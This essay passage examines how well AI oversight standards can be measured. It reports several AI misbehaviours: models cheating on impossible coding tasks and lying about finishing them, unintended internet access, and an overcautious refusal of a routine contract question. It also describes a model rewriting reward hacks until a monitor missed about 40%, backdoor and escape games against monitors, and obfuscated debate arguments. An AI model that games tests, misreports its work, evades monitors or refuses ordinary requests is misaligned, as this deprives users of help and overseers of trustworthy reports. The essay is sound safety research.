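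Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably detected, to make them harder to spot. After one attempt, all of them still counted as severe. After up to 50 attempts, with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. It concluded that the monitoring was sufficient to give "strong (though not perfect) observability" of reward hacks. But in its account of the test, Anthropic doesn't say what detection rate would have been too low, or how often the monitor raised false alarms.

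The claims that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report are in words rather than rates. One is that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, is "likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice every serious problem, because it had run an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and found out only through a large retrospective review. The 90% detection rate came from examples of reward hacking that Anthropic had chosen to test, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the company would notice a failure like this one.

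## Can these standards be applied when nobody knows the right answers?

Researchers calculate uplift, PGR and absolute accuracy from counts of correct answers, so someone has to know which answers are correct. Oversight is most needed on questions where nobody does, such as whether a new kind of proof holds or whether a model is hiding its aims. Researchers can't calculate any of the three standards in those cases, and the measurements they can still make are much less informative.

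### What remains of each standard

As questions get harder, the accuracy of people working alone falls towards chance. With two possible answers, uplift is then assisted accuracy minus 50 percentage points, so it gives no information beyond absolute accuracy, and an overseer who is right 51% of the time has a positive uplift. People can also do worse than chance if a model has learned to make wrong answers convincing. Help that raised their accuracy from 30% to 45% would count as an uplift of 15 points, even though 45% is still below chance.

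Without the right answers, researchers can record how often an assistant changed people's minds and how confident it made them, but they can't tell whether the changes were for the better.

Without the right answers, a developer cannot calculate PGR, because they cannot score the weak supervisor or the student, or train a ceiling model on correct labels. They can still measure how often the student and the supervisor disagree, but the same disagreement rate is compatible with very different values of PGR. Suppose the two disagree on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions and, unknown to the developer, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling would be 95%. If the student is right whenever they disagree, its accuracy is 90% and PGR is 0.8. If it is wrong whenever they disagree, its accuracy is 50% and PGR is −0.8.

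Disagreement is more useful for absolute accuracy. When two overseers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong:

**Average error rate of the two overseers ≥ half the share of questions on which they disagree**

If two overseers disagree on 10% of the questions, their error rates average at least 5%, so they can't both meet a requirement of 99% accuracy. A developer can therefore sometimes show that overseers are not good enough without knowing any of the right answers. The same method can't show that overseers are good enough, because two that always agree might be making the same mistakes, which is quite likely if both are copies of one model.

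### Testing where experts still know the answers

The usual workaround is to test a method on questions that experts can answer and assume that it will keep working on questions they can't. Sandwiching does this, but it tests only the gap between non-experts and experts, while the method will eventually have to cover the gap between experts and something more capable. Extrapolating from the first gap to the second assumes that the size of the gap makes little difference, or at least a predictable one, to how well the method works.

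For *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, four MIT researchers tried to measure that difference. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and chooses a side.
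- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious change in a working program, and the overseer has to flag it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Each model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

**Overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))**

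The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point lead there means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

Finally, they estimated how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap. Their estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each have a 73% chance overall (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The last column of the table uses the number of steps that gives the best odds.

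| Game | As models become more capable | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseers improve faster than opponents | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponents improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest absolute score, 51.7%, but perhaps the smallest improvement over chance. A judge who chose sides at random would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

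These percentages are projections from fitted lines, not observed results. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, the strongest opponents won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers, while the projection has them winning 90%. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. When a backdoor did work, overseers were no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it. The researchers could score most of these games only because they knew who the Mafia player was or where the backdoor was. In Wargames, the result itself depended on a model's judgment, since the model that narrated the story decided whether the AI had escaped.

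I would not put much weight on the exact rates, but the way the two sides improve matters for any test of oversight.

Suppose an overseer starts 200 points ahead of its opponent in some game. Each extra 100 points of general ability adds 100 points to the opponent's rating in that game, but only 50 to the overseer's.

| | Overseer's lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 76% |
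| Both gain 400 points of general ability | 0 | 50% |
| Only the opponent gains 400 points | −200 | 24% |

In the second row, the gap in general ability is the same as at the start, yet the overseer fails about twice as often. So an overseer that passes at one gap may fail at a wider gap, or at the same gap between two more capable models. It would still pass if opponents gained nothing from being more capable, as seemed roughly true in Debate and Wargames. To find out which case applies, developers need results at several gaps and several levels of ability, and some reason to believe that the trend continues.

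Even a steady success rate can be too low if a single failure can't be undone. An overseer with a 90% chance of success in each round is more likely than not to fail at least once in seven rounds.

### Training on easy cases and relying on them for hard ones

Developers could instead train a model on easy problems that people can check, and rely on it to behave equally well on harder ones that they can't. This may not work, because in the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

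In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine the idea for alignment research, which AI agents have begun to do. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to score. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at predicting those results even if the tests measure honesty poorly.

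Measuring how well the skill transfers requires scoring the true task, which is the original problem. EleutherAI made a similar point about weak-to-strong training. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, and the other is to get better at judging the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight. The second is circular if the only evidence that the oversight method works also comes from easier tasks.

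Some evidence suggests that models behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having finished. Newer models have since replaced both. A test with only solvable problems would not have revealed this behaviour, and developers can't always tell in advance which problems are impossible.

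Training may also change which errors remain. If a model learns from human approval, training discourages only the mistakes that people notice. The errors left on hard tasks would then be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing for this by having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

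The approach remains attractive because there are many checkable tasks. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to build an AI assistant that answers questions about another model, such as whether it has an objective it would not disclose. Transluce would train the assistant on many verified oversight tasks and then fine-tune it to answer questions in ordinary language.

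The assistant would help turn each question into one an experiment can test, which could make some uncheckable questions checkable. But someone still has to decide whether the experiment would answer the original question. For example, a test for hidden objectives might be easy to score but fail to detect the objective that matters.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could score some judgments later by recording the overseer's verdicts and comparing them with what happened. For example, a forecast turns out right or wrong, and a program that the overseer approved either fails or keeps running. Unlike the other approaches, this one provides ground truth from the cases the developer cares about.

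Waiting for the outcome to show whether a judgment was right works only if the outcome becomes visible in time to be useful and mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable. Scientists have often been able to wait. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Their mistake did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on being corrected in time, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

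The observed outcomes may also be a biased sample. If an overseer rejects a program, nobody runs it, so nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake. If the overseer approves a program with a well-hidden backdoor, the harm may go unnoticed for years. Later outcomes can therefore overstate an overseer's accuracy, especially when it is checking the work of a model that is good at hiding what it has done.

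Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding the wait by using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The experimenters know how each project turned out, but the outcomes aren't in the training data. They could then test whether non-experts reach the right conclusion with the model's help. Using older, weaker models would give them more finished projects to choose from.

Settled questions are a promising source of difficult questions with known answers, but using them means assuming that they resemble open ones. They are probably easier on average, since someone has managed to settle them.

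### When experts disagree

Several oversight methods, including debate, try to reduce a hard question to smaller ones that a person can judge. If people could reliably judge all the smaller questions, developers could set a required accuracy for those without knowing the answer to the hard one.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will always work. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. But suppose the hard question is whether a company's next AI agent is scheming. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new agent. Experts may well disagree about that, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment.

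It is hard to define 95% accuracy on such a question. If three out of five experts think the experiment is relevant, researchers could score an overseer who agrees with them as correct. But this measures agreement with the majority, and the other two experts may be right. Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking up a question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in alignment research. The method could therefore improve people's judgment without giving anyone a clear standard for deciding when that judgment is good enough.

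Correct answers to the smaller questions can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and makes all ten misleading. The probability is now at least 10%, about a million times higher. An overseer who assesses each paper correctly but overlooks what they have in common could badly underestimate the risk.

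### How much does success on checkable tasks prove?

Researchers disagree sharply about the prospects for aligning superhuman AI. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on its dangers, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected the problem to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

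But Irving doesn't assume that success on today's tasks will carry over. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that none of the existing data comes from superhuman AI and that behaviour could change as models pass human level. Irving contrasted this with a view that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, held when they both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise.

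Irving gave two examples of generalisation going wrong. Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. In the board game Go, a model that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against weak players, and then loses badly to a strong one. The Go example is the closer parallel to oversight, because a model trained against a weak overseer could likewise learn whatever gets past that overseer, and its results would look excellent until someone more capable checked them.

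The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought this might be true but didn't want to depend on it. He said he had asked a recent Claude model a routine question about a rental contract, and it treated the question as a possible cyberattack and refused to answer. An overcautious refusal is a fairly mild failure, and one anecdote isn't conclusive, but it suggests that more capable models still sometimes generalise poorly.

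Irving prefers to study the untested cases indirectly, through small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle and through mathematical models of superhuman AI. Beth Barnes found one such obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in experiments she ran at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which didn't sound convincing.

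Current AI debates are a poor test for this problem because, according to Irving, models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. A debate method could therefore pass today's tests and fail once models can make longer arguments. A mathematical model could reveal such a failure in advance, although it would depend on assumptions about what superhuman AI will be like. Irving says nobody can yet prove that any oversight method in use would work at scale, even in a simplified mathematical setting.
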